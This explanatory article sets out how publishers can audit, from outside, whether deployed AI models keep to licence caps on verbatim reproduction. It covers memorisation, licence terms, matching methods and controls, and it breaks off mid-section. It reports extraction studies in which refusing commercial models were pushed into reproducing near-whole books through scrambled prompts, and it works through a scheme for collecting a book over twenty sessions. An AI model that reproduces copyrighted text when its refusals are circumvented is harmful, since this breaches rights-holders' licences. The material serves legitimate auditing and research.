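# Testing from outside whether a deployed AI model keeps to licence limits on verbatim reproduction

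## How a licensed text can reappear in a model's answers

An output limit is a licence term that caps how much of a text an AI model may reproduce word for word. Publishers can negotiate one when they license books or articles as training data for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. HarperCollins obtained a cap of 200 consecutive words and/or 5% of a book's text, according to the US Authors Guild and the Australian Society of Authors.

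In such a deal, the company that runs the model (the provider) promises the publisher (the licensor) that it will limit verbatim reproduction. To check this, the publisher may have only the access any customer has, through a chat window or an API (the interface through which other software sends prompts to a model and receives its answers). It can ask the model for text from its own book and read the reply. How much the reply reveals depends on how books get into a model and on any software between the model and the user.

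### Tokens, prediction and training

A language model works on tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as an example. After "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", many people would guess "foolishness", even if they had never read Dickens, because the context suggests the opposite of wisdom. Software then picks one token, usually with some randomness that favours the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of several hundred words takes several hundred runs. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers.

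The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that begin as random values. During training, a program compares the model's prediction at each position in a text with the token that really comes next, then adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable. Training once on the sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England" makes "people" slightly more likely after "there are few". Lemony Snicket's "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book" makes "sights" more likely instead. Over millions of texts, these adjustments mostly produce general knowledge of the language, such as that a plural noun tends to follow "few".

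Training can still make a model memorise a sentence exactly. The linguist Noam Chomsky made up "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of grammatical nonsense, so general knowledge of English would not be enough to predict it. Researchers whom the Copyright Office cites tested the sentence on Meta's Llama 3. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each word after that more than 90%.

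### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a training text if its weights store that text in a recoverable form. Extraction means getting the model to output the text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls memorisation a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs. Only memorised text can be extracted, but for some memorised text every attempt at extraction fails.

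*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that a model can store a text as statistical patterns, because a pattern can be as narrow as one sentence. For example, "regarded" comes after "widely" in the first line of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, and a model that learns enough patterns like this contains the book. The Llama 3 result supports this argument, which the paper makes in reply to AI companies. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains "no copy of the training data", and OpenAI described weights as large strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships.

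Whether a model contains a text matters a good deal in copyright law, because a model that contains a book may itself count as a copy of it. It matters less for an output limit, which covers only the model's answers, so a memorised passage that never appears in an answer does not breach it. The licensor cannot look up which passages a model has memorised, because the model keeps no index of them. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that there is no way to query a model for a list of these passages, or for the prompts that would produce each one.

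Coincidence is a poor explanation when a model reproduces a long passage, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At 90% per token, a model produces a given run of 50 tokens (about 37 English words) roughly once in 200 tries. A 200-word passage is about 270 tokens long, and at 90% per token its chance falls below one in a trillion. To produce it even one time in ten, the model has to give the average token a probability above 99%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, write that when a model assigns such high probabilities to token after token of a training text, it has almost always memorised the text.

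### Why only some texts

Most training text leaves no recoverable copy. Cooper and Lemley's team tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. One exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it wrote out nearly the whole book.

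Repetition in the training data explains much of why models memorise some texts and not others. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) lists it among the clearest predictors of memorisation. A survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), reports that models trained on data containing duplicates generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on a deduplicated version. Memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of duplicates, and models seldom memorise a text that has few.

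Model size is the other well-established factor. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that memorisation rises by about the same amount each time the number of weights doubles. This trend held in other model families, where the trend for duplicates was less clear. Larger models can also memorise a text after fewer repetitions, a consistent finding in the literature that *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews.

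Memorisation can rise sharply with model size. In an experiment in *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 1 to 13 billion weights memorised less than 1% of 200 documents on average after up to six passes over them. The 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 memorised 47% and 67%. The largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, had memorised more than 10% of the control documents before the experiment began.

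None of this predicts whether a model will reproduce a given book, and Cooper and colleagues concede that nobody fully understands why models memorize some texts and not others. It does suggest that a licensor should first test bestsellers that reviews, fan sites and pirate collections have copied many times over. A model is probably less likely to reproduce a backlist title that appears in the training data only as the licensed file. An audit of bestsellers alone is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the list. When a model does reproduce a bestseller, it may have learned the text from copies other than the licensed one.

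### What surrounds the model

Nobody who uses a chatbot deals with the model alone. The provider wraps it in other software, and the whole is the deployed system. Several parts of it can act on a request for chapter one:

- The model itself, with whatever it has memorised.
- Training to refuse. After the main training, the provider trains the model further so that it declines certain requests.
- Hidden instructions, or a system prompt, which the provider puts ahead of the user's words. ChatGPT's appear at one time to have included an order not to make pictures in the style of artists whose latest work dates from after 1912.
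- A search or retrieval tool, which fetches documents while the system prepares its answer and adds their text to the prompt.
- An output filter, software that compares the answer with protected text and blocks or cuts it before the user sees it. Some systems filter the incoming prompt as well.

Refusal training, hidden instructions and filters can stop a model from reproducing a memorised book without removing it from the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial systems in August and September 2025 to continue well-known books word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried many scrambled versions of the request. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in long, almost exact passages, which it had already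 memorised when it was refusing. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%, so the test does not show how much more of the book it had memorised. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, and the researchers do not claim to have found the most that each system would reproduce.

The team had black-box access, as a licensor would: they could send prompts and read answers.

| What a black-box tester sees | What stays hidden |
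|---|---|
| Its own prompts and the text of each answer | The weights, and the probability of each token |
| A refusal, or the point where an answer breaks off | Which part of the system caused it |
| Any settings that the app or API exposes | The hidden instructions and any fixed settings |
| Links, if the product cites its sources | Documents that the system fetched but did not cite |
| Its own conversations | Everyone else's conversations, and the provider's logs |

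An outside tester's greatest disadvantage is not being able to see the token probabilities. With an open-weight model, Cooper and colleagues can use a single run to calculate the chance that the model will produce a particular 50-token passage, without generating any text. A tester outside a commercial system has to send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often the passage appears.

### Three routes into an answer

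A model's answer can reproduce protected text that the model memorised in training, that the system has just fetched from a page, or that the user included in the prompt.

The best-known dispute about the weights began in December 2023, when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Its complaint showed GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles for hundreds of words with a few scattered changes. The newspaper had prompted the model with the articles' openings, from a sentence to several paragraphs long. OpenAI objected that the *Times* had "intentionally manipulated prompts, often including lengthy excerpts of articles". Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a prompt can only bring out what training has already put into the model, and they call such an output "a kind of existence proof". The excerpt explains which article the model continued, but not how the model came to have the rest of the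 text.

With retrieval, a model can quote text that has left no trace in its weights. The U.S. Copyright Office describes how Claude, when asked which show won Outstanding Drama at the 2024 Emmys, can write search queries, send them to a search engine, receive the full text of the top articles and answer from those. The model could even quote an article published that morning. Whether a licence for training data covers such quotation depends on the licence's wording.

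The prompt is the easiest source to overlook. Cooper gives the example of a user who types "Repeat after me" followed by the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. A chatbot that repeats the sentence is following an instruction, which is not evidence of memorisation. A prompt can also supply the words less directly. Cooper criticises a study that prompted models with detailed plot summaries of book passages and then counted matches as short as five words, after removing only exact five-word overlaps with the prompt. If a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a late decision to go down to the marsh, a capable model may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having trained on the book.

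Reproduced text looks the same whether it came from the prompt, retrieval or the model's weights. Testers can rule out the prompt by checking what they sent. They can try to rule out retrieval by turning search off, if the product allows it, but they have to trust the provider's account of what that setting does. If a long passage still appears, the weights are the likely source.

Testers need only one answer that exceeds the limit, through a route the licence covers, to show a breach. If a thousand answers stay within the limit, they can conclude only that breaches are uncommon for those prompts on that system, because the model may reproduce a memorised passage once in ten thousand tries, or only in reply to a prompt that nobody sent.

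## What the licences promise and what would count as a breach

Most licences between publishers and AI companies are confidential. The academic publisher De Gruyter Brill warns in its *Information for authors on artificial intelligence* that non-disclosure clauses will usually keep it from sharing details. Outsiders therefore rely on trade journalists, authors' organisations and publishers' own statements for information about output limits, and these accounts sometimes disagree.

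### The published terms

HarperCollins has the most specific terms on the public record. *Harper Strikes Deal to License Nonfiction Books for AI* (Cader, 2024) reported that the publisher had agreed to let a major AI company train on selected older nonfiction titles, and that it was asking authors to opt in by signing a contract amendment. The AI company pays $5,000 a title for three years, half of which goes to the author. HarperCollins did not name the company, but one unnamed person told Bloomberg that it was Microsoft, which wanted the books for a model it had not yet announced, according to *Microsoft Is HarperCollins AI Licensee* (Publishers Lunch, 2024).

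The Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024) gives the fullest account of the limit, written after the society had reviewed the news reports and spoken to the head of HarperCollins Australia. It describes a cap of 200 consecutive words and/or 5% of the book's text across all the outputs in one user session. The Authors Guild gives the same two figures without mentioning a session. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* states that users "will not be able to get access to" more than those amounts.

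eWeek describes the same figures as a cap on how much of each book goes into training. This is almost certainly a mistake, since an AI company would hardly pay $5,000 to train on a twentieth of a book. HarperCollins's own statement mentions "clear guardrails around model output", and the head of the Authors Guild praised the deal for limiting verbatim output in Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024).

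Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, signed with Microsoft in the same year. Informa told investors that the deal was non-exclusive and included access to its content and data. Microsoft pays more than $10 million for initial access and an undisclosed sum in each of the following years, according to The Bookseller. A spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the agreement includes "limits on verbatim text reproduction" and is similar to those Taylor & Francis already has with many other partners. Neither company has published a numerical limit, so a Taylor & Francis author testing a model would not know how much text was too much, although the publisher could check its contract.

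The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses works on behalf of many publishers, sells a standard *AI Systems Training License* and publishes a guide to its terms. According to the guide, the licence excludes outputs that are "substantially similar" to a work used in training, "substantially intact portions" of any work, and text "in the style of" an author. Licensees may let their systems produce short quotations, short summaries and answers based on what the model has learned. The guide gives no word count for any of these limits.

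Publishers have signed many more deals since 2024. The UK's Publishers Association expected the number of publishers in the market to almost double in 2026, according to UKSG's *Content Superpower* (2026). Wiley earned $49 million from AI deals in its 2026 fiscal year, a figure that Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026) quotes from Publishers Weekly. The HarperCollins figures are still the only public numbers among these deals, and the newer material shows how much the terms can vary:

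- De Gruyter Brill negotiates case by case. If an AI company can guarantee proper citation, the publisher allows quotation and looks carefully at the amount. If not, it insists on training use only.
- Authors Guild's *AI Licensing*, revised in November 2025, explains that under a training-only licence the model's owner "must block any uses of your work in outputs". In effect, this is a limit of zero words.
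- The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency offers a new licence for training, fine-tuning and retrieval. The page that describes it, Copyright Licensing Agency's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses*, does not mention an output limit.
- Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective scheme in November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, quotes a description of payments that depend partly on how much content an AI product uses or displays. A publisher paid this way may be happy to see long quotations.

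Some publishers reassure authors instead of setting a limit. The academic press Intellect tells its authors that "LLMs do not replicate or paraphrase content verbatim". This claim about model behaviour is wrong as a general rule, since researchers extracted a near-complete *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Two numbers joined by "and/or"

HarperCollins's limits are 200 words for a single unbroken run of text and 5% of the book for the running total. These limits are equal for a 4,000-word book. For a shorter text, such as a 1,000-word picture book, the 5% cap is tighter, at 50 words. Most nonfiction is far longer, and in an 80,000-word book the 5% cap is 4,000 words, or twenty runs of 200.

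Both caps apply if "and" joins them, so a single run of 201 words is a breach. If "or" joins them, the provider could argue that staying within either cap is enough. A model could then output 4,000 consecutive words, roughly a chapter, because that is no more than 5% of the book. It could also output nearly the whole book in one session by dropping a word after every 200, since no run would exceed 200 words.

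| Output in one session, from an 80,000-word book | Share of the book | If both caps apply | If either cap is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 250 words | 0.3% | Breach | No breach |
| 25 separate runs of 180 words | 5.6% | Breach | No breach |
| One run of 4,500 words | 5.6% | Breach | Breach |

If staying within either cap were enough, the limit would be nearly worthless to the publisher, which is a good reason to doubt that the parties meant it that way. In ordinary English, "no more than A or B" also tends to mean that neither may be exceeded. Still, a tester who has not seen the contract should record both measurements for every answer and report which caps it exceeds. A run of more than 4,000 words from an 80,000-word book exceeds both caps, so it is a breach on either reading. GPT-4.1's 4.0% of *Harry Potter* would have stayed within the 5% cap, so a licensor could have objected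 to it only under the 200-word cap.

### A whole book in twenty sessions

The Australian Society of Authors asked how the limit would stop someone from collecting small pieces of a book over many sessions. The wording that the society reports would not prevent this.

Suppose a user divides an 80,000-word book into 400 passages of 200 words. In the first session the user obtains passages 1, 21, 41 and so on up to 381, and in the second, passages 2, 22, 42 up to 382. Each session yields 20 passages, or 4,000 words, which is exactly 5% of the book. No two passages from the same session are adjacent, so no run is longer than 200 words. After twenty sessions the user has the entire book and has stayed within both caps in every session.

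Few books would be at risk in practice, because the model would have to have memorised the whole text and be able to start from any of 400 places in it. But the calculation shows that a tester could recover a complete licensed book without finding a breach, depending on which outputs count together:

| Outputs that count together towards the 5% | How someone could still collect the whole 80,000-word book |
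|---|---|
| Those in one answer | 20 answers, all in one conversation |
| Those in one session | 20 sessions by the same user |
| Those that one user receives | 20 users who pool what they receive |
| Those that all users receive | Not possible, since everyone shares one allowance of 4,000 words |

A single allowance shared by all users would close the gap, but ordinary quotation would soon use it up. If 100 readers each received a different 50-word quotation, that would total 5,000 words, or 6.25% of an 80,000-word book. The provider would have to keep a permanent count for every licensed title, and outside testers could not check it because they see only their own conversations. Providers seem unlikely to agree to this.

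"Session" needs a definition, because in a chat window it could mean one conversation, one login or one day's use. An API often has no sessions in this sense, because the customer's software resends the earlier messages with each new request. If each request counts as a new session, the 5% cap applies only to single answers. A tester using the API should therefore report the total text reproduced for each request and for each chain of connected requests.

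### What else a tester has to settle

Several smaller points also affect the count, and a tester should decide them before sending any prompts, so that the results cannot influence the choice:

- Whether almost exact copies count. If only exact runs do, a model could output 401 words and stay within the 200-word cap by changing word 201. Changing 398 words, about 0.5% of the text, would be enough to keep every run in an 80,000-word book within the cap. How to measure a near copy is a separate problem of matching.
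- What "the book's text" includes. If an 80,000-word book has another 20,000 words of notes and index, 5% is either 4,000 or 5,000 words.
- Whether repeats count. A model that gives the same 200-word passage twenty times has output 4,000 words but only 0.25% of the book.
- Whether the limit outlasts the licence. The HarperCollins licence runs for three years. Unless the AI company renews, it must then stop using the books for training, fine-tuning or testing. The Australian Society of Authors doubts that a company can remove them from a model it has already trained, so the model may still be able to reproduce a book after the licence ends.
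- Whether the limit covers text that a user obtains by deliberately defeating the provider's safeguards.

The products that the limit covers are harder to identify. Bloomberg's source linked the HarperCollins books to a model that Microsoft had not announced, and Times Higher Education suggested only that the Taylor & Francis content might help improve Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Someone who tests Copilot today cannot tell from its answers whether the model behind it was trained on either publisher's licensed files. A provider can also fine-tune the model (train it further on other data) or use its answers to train a smaller one, and either new model may keep some of the memorised text. The possible licensees listed in Copyright Clearance Center's *AI Systems Training License* (2026) include companies that build systems to sell to others. A limit on "the model's outputs" may or may not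 apply when the model is used in another company's product.

The wording that the Australian Society of Authors reports caps how much of the book appears in the outputs, so it should not matter whether the model learned the text from the licensed copy or from another one. If the contract limits only reproduction of "the licensed material", the provider can more easily argue that the passage came from somewhere else.

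A quotation that would breach a training licence can be allowed if the AI company has also paid for retrieval. The Copyright Clearance Center's training licence excludes retrieval, but its Annual Copyright License allows it for a company's internal business. According to the Authors Guild, retrieval licences may include the right to quote verbatim. Some publishers sell both kinds of access, so a provider could answer a complaint about a 300-word passage by pointing to a different contract. The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* lists training, retrieval, and features that let a reader chat with a book as separate rights. A tester needs to know which of these rights the provider has bought.

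Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a court dispute over the scope of a licence between Fastcase, a legal research company, and Alexi, an AI company that had licensed its data. Fastcase believed the licence did not allow Alexi's use of the data. Alexi replied that the agreement's intention "was never to preclude" using the data as source material for its generative AI product. Fastcase ended the licence and sued, and in December 2025 Alexi asked the court to restore the relationship while the case went on.

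Whether a single answer over the limit is a breach also depends on how strong the provider's duty is. It is a breach if the provider promised a result. If the provider promised only reasonable efforts, one long passage shows that its safeguards failed once, and the licensor would still have to show that they were inadequate. The provider holds most of the evidence for that. The HarperCollins limit, as reported, sounds like a promised result, but the same deal requires the AI company to deal promptly with any breach of copyright that comes to its attention, which suggests that the parties expected some failures. A provider might argue that it breaks the agreement only if it fails to act after a complaint. A tester who finds a passage over the limit should therefore report it to the provider with the date and repeat the test later, because the provider's response may matter as much as the passage.

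### Word counts and legal judgments

Once the parties have settled these definitions, a computer can apply a numeric limit. It compares each answer with the book, finds the longest copied run, adds up all the copied text and checks whether either figure exceeds its cap. Two testers who use the same definitions and the same answers will get the same result, even over a hundred thousand answers.

The phrase "substantially similar" in the Copyright Clearance Center's guide comes from copyright law, where judges and juries decide whether one work has taken too much of another's protected expression. They consider the importance of what was taken as well as the amount. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted about 300 words, or 0.15%, of Gerald Ford's unpublished 200,000-word memoir, partly because the quotations included the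 heart of the book. That case was about fair use, a defence to infringement, but it shows why no percentage can replace the legal test. The UK Copyright Licensing Agency's terms for the use of AI tools at work rely on a similar judgment. One example in Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* is a document with several long verbatim sections that make up "a substantial part of the original work".

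Counting words can also show a breach where a judge would see no harm. Lincoln's Gettysburg Address is about 270 words. If a licensed history book prints it in full, a model that recites the speech has reproduced more than 200 consecutive words of the book, even though nobody owns the speech and the model probably learned it from thousands of other copies. A sensible tester would first remove quotations and public-domain passages from the reference text, and agree with the provider that they do not count.

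The opposite error matters more to a licensor. A model could retell a chapter sentence by sentence, with the same examples in the same order, and never repeat more than ten words in a row. This would not exceed the HarperCollins caps if they count only exact text, but it might well breach the Copyright Clearance Center's terms. A tester can use software to find the answers closest to the original, but a lawyer has to judge whether they breach those terms, and the two sides' lawyers may disagree. A tester can therefore count breaches of a numeric limit, but under a similarity standard can usually report only suspicious answers. The strongest case would be a nearly complete copy of a chapter.

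## Deciding whether an output is a copy

To apply a numeric limit, a tester needs software that measures how much of an answer matches the book. The strictest measure counts only unbroken runs of identical words. Looser ones allow a few edits, join neighbouring matches into one passage, or compare meaning instead of wording. An answer can far exceed a limit under one measure and stay within it under another.

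### The longest identical run

The natural way to read "200 consecutive words" is as a limit on the longest common substring, which is the longest run of words that two texts share. A program finds it by splitting the book and the answer into words and comparing the two sequences. Ahmed and colleagues used this measure as a quick first check. They gave each system the start of a book's opening lines and continued only if the reply contained one unbroken run that covered at least 60% of the lines that followed.

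Even this simple measure depends on what counts as a word and what counts as identical. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned commercial models until the models reproduced long passages from copyrighted books. Their software splits text at punctuation, so it counts "don't" as two words, where most contracts would presumably count one. They also searched two collections of web text, each of several trillion tokens, for the reproduced passages. When they required identical strings, about 90% of the longest passages were missing from the collections. When they ignored capital letters and punctuation, far fewer were missing, including about 13% of passages of more than 150 words.

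Differences between editions of a book can also break a run of matching words. Cooper reproduces a page of *Harry Potter* text that his team extracted from Llama 3.1 70B. One of the few differences from the reference copy is "Mum" in one and "Mom" in the other, probably because the British and American editions differ. An exact count restarts at each such word, so a tester should compare answers with every edition in circulation.

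A few changed words can hide a long copy altogether. Here is an invented sentence of 24 words, for which a licence might set a limit of 8 consecutive words:

> The lighthouse keeper wound the clock each evening before supper, and when the storm came in from the west he counted the ships twice.

A model could return it with every sixth word changed:

> The lighthouse keeper wound the watch each evening before supper, and once the storm came in from due west he counted the ships again.

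Twenty of the 24 words are the same and in the same places, but the longest identical run is five words, so the copy is within the limit. Multiplying everything by 25 gives the HarperCollins limit of 200 words, with one changed word in every 150. A model that copied a 3,000-word chapter this way would change 20 words and reproduce the other 2,980, with no run longer than 149 words. The chapter would also be under 4% of an 80,000-word book, so it would exceed neither of the HarperCollins caps. This can happen without the provider intending it, because the random choice of tokens will now and then produce a synonym.

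### Edit distance

Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) use two versions in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Hamming distance counts the positions where the texts differ, which gives 4 for the altered lighthouse sentence. Hamming distance works badly when a word is added. If the copy begins "The old lighthouse keeper" and is otherwise exact, every later word shifts by one place, and 23 of the first 24 positions no longer match. Levenshtein distance allows insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, so it gives 1 for the same copy.

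An output is near-verbatim if its distance from the original is no greater than some tolerance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues illustrate the effect of allowing this tolerance with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an open-weight model. When the software always took the most probable next token, the model wrote a slightly altered version, which an exact comparison would have missed. With ordinary random choice, the model had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact passage, and a 35.8% chance of writing either that or one of two slightly altered versions. In a larger test on Wikipedia text, the share of passages that the researchers could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57% once they allowed small differences. For some passages, the model had no measurable chance of producing an exact copy but a chance above 85% of producing a near-verbatim one.

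Licences rarely say how many edits a passage can contain and still count as a copy, so the tester has to choose a tolerance and justify it. The same research group has used five edits in 50 tokens, which means a passage still counts as a copy with one token in ten changed. That is much looser than is needed to detect the altered chapter. A provider could reasonably argue that a clause about "consecutive words" covers only exact matches, so a tester should report the exact result alongside the near-verbatim one.

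Edit distance suits only texts of similar length that the tester has already lined up. If a 2,000-word essay contains 300 words copied from a book, its distance from any passage in the book is large because the other 1,700 words count as edits.

### Block matching

Block matching finds the copied stretches inside a longer answer and adds them up. Ahmed and colleagues needed a method like this because their systems produced whole chapters with small errors scattered through them. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book that appears in the output in long, ordered, almost exact blocks. They calculate it as follows:

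1. Find identical blocks. The program locates the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then repeats the search in the text before that run and in the text after it.
2. Merge across tiny gaps. It joins neighbouring blocks if no more than 2 unmatched words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ in length by no more than 1 word. It then discards any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
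3. Merge across larger gaps. It joins the surviving blocks if the gaps are no longer than 10 words and differ by no more than 3. It then discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Divide. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that remain and divides by the number of words in the book.

Words in the gaps never count towards the total. Each gap in the altered chapter is a single word, so step 2 joins everything into one block of 2,980 matching words. Ahmed and colleagues give a real example from *Frankenstein*, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output matched the book in six blocks. The first merge reduced these to three and the second to one, with 141 matching words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version of a passage from *The Da Vinci Code* also contained runs of words identical to the book's, but the program counted none of them because they were too short and too far apart.

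The order of the steps can greatly change the result for broken passages. Suppose an answer contains three blocks of 60, 12 and 45 words that are identical to the source.

| Unmatched words between the blocks | What the program does | Words counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 7 | Joins 60 and 12 in step 2, then adds 45 in step 3 | 117 |
| 5, then 5 | Discards the 12-word block in step 2, which leaves a gap of 22 words between the others, so step 3 discards both | 0 |

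Both answers copy 117 words. Ahmed and colleagues accepted such losses because they wanted memorisation to be the only possible explanation for every passage they counted.

The procedure also misses text that appears out of order. If a model writes chapter two and then chapter one, the program anchors on the longest shared run and can match only what comes before it in both texts or after it in both texts, so one chapter goes unmatched. The researchers suggest running the comparison again on the unmatched text, which would recover that chapter. A passage that the model repeats counts once, because each part of the book can belong to only one block.

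These choices suit a study of memorisation better than a licence audit. If a model produced fifty separate 90-word passages from an 80,000-word book in one session, it would have reproduced 4,500 words, or 5.6% of the book. That exceeds a 5% cap, but the near-verbatim recall would be zero. The procedure can also overcount copying. Because the first merge happens before any block is discarded, it could in principle join a text in which every third word has been replaced, and a provider could reasonably argue that this is no longer a verbatim copy. An auditor can keep the four steps but should set the gap and length thresholds to fit the clause.

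### Memorisation and breach need different lengths

A matching passage can be evidence that the model memorised the text or that the provider broke the licence limit, but the two conclusions require matches of different lengths.

Short matches are unreliable evidence of memorisation because they can occur by chance, and a capable model can often predict how an ordinary sentence continues. Researchers therefore conventionally require a match of at least 50 tokens, which is roughly 37 English words according to Cooper and about 38 according to Ahmed and colleagues.

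In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably a short exact match shows that a model has memorised a passage. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With continuations of 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the new ones, whose text turned out to be in the training data as well.

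To breach the clause, a match only has to be longer than the clause allows. Under a 200-word limit, a 201-word run is a breach even if the tester cannot explain how the model came by it, provided that the licence covers the route and the words did not come from the tester. A 60-word run is good evidence of memorisation but does not breach that limit. The tester does not need to apply the 37-word convention, because any run over 200 words also satisfies it.

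Before measuring how much a model has copied, the tester should remove any text that was in the prompt or in a page that a search tool fetched. If a tester pastes in 150 words of a chapter and the reply repeats them and continues with the next 60, the output contains a run of 210 words from the book, but the model supplied only 60. Testers can avoid disputes over this by sending short prompts. Ahmed and colleagues gave their systems only a sentence or two from the start of each book, and all the other text came from the model.

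The 5% cap is harder, because it adds up pieces without setting a minimum length for each one. Without a minimum, the total would include stock phrases that the book and the answer happen to share, such as "at the end of the day". In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues compared books with unrelated books and found that runs of five or more shared words covered 0.9% of a book on average. When they compared each book with their fine-tuned models' output about unrelated books, using 100 answers for each excerpt, average coverage was 11.1%. An auditor who collected that many answers and counted five-word runs would therefore find that a model that had copied nothing exceeded the 5% cap. The parties need to agree a minimum length for the pieces that count towards the total, and the 37-word convention is a reasonable place to start.

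### Negative controls

A negative control is the same test run on text the model cannot have seen. Any "copies" it finds are false alarms, so the control shows how often the test raises them. For books, the usual control is a title published after the model's training data ended, preferably by the same author or in the same genre.

Cooper and colleagues describe two tests for memorisation that look convincing until someone runs a control. In the first, they told the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages they gave it, and it reproduced training text and new text at equal rates, in 3,000 attempts with each. The second is a published method that searches for a prompt shorter than the target text that makes the model produce it. With Llama 2 13B, this works on the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", but it also works on a remark that the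 basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but the method's success is not evidence that it did.

Their paper turns the control into a calculation. The tester gives each passage a score, such as the longest run of it that appears in 20 answers. The tester does the same for a set of control passages, with the same kind of prompts and the same settings. The chance that a passage the model had never seen would score as high as the licensed one is then at most:

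(1 + the number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (the number of controls + 1)

If a licensed passage outscores all 99 controls, its p-value is 1 in 100. With only 19 controls, the p-value cannot fall below 1 in 20, however high the passage scores. The limit on the false-alarm rate applies to each passage separately, so a tester who tries 400 passages at the 1-in-100 level should expect up to four false alarms even if the model has memorised nothing.

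A new book used as a control can contain old text. Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent prequel to *The Hunger Games*, as the control for the earlier book, and found that it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They removed such quotations before setting the threshold for counting a passage as memorised. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller in the same collection of training books. Their calculation uses token probabilities, which a licensor testing a commercial system does not have, but the licensor can choose controls in the same way.

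A publisher is unusually well placed to run controls because it holds manuscripts that nobody outside has read. It would have to check that the provider will not train on the prompts. For a 200-word limit, the controls should produce no hits. A hit would probably mean a fault in the test, such as a search tool left on or a prompt that contains the passage.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

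The most prominent recent claim about copying led to a dispute over match length, prompts and controls. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a passage of prose from a summary of its plot. In some runs, they trained the models on other books by the author under test. In others, they trained them only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested books by 32 other authors. They divided each of 81 test books into excerpts and had GPT-4o summarise every excerpt at about half its length. They then gave the fine-tuned model each summary and asked it 100 times to write the passage.

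The study's main measure, book memorization coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall inside a run of five or more words matching any of the answers. The count excludes five-word stretches that also appeared in the prompt. Ordinary GPT-4o covered 7.36% of a book on average and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, coverage reached 85–90% for some books, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words. In one answer, DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced more than 400 words of Joan Didion's essay on self-respect. It was given a summary that reused some of her short phrases, such as "as an antidote to crying", but no long run of her text.

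Cooper published a critique in September 2026, after people involved in copyright lawsuits, or considering one, had asked him about the paper. He accepts that the long runs are genuine. He wrote that a model could not plausibly assemble a 200-word match by rearranging the words of a summary. His objections are to the coverage figure:

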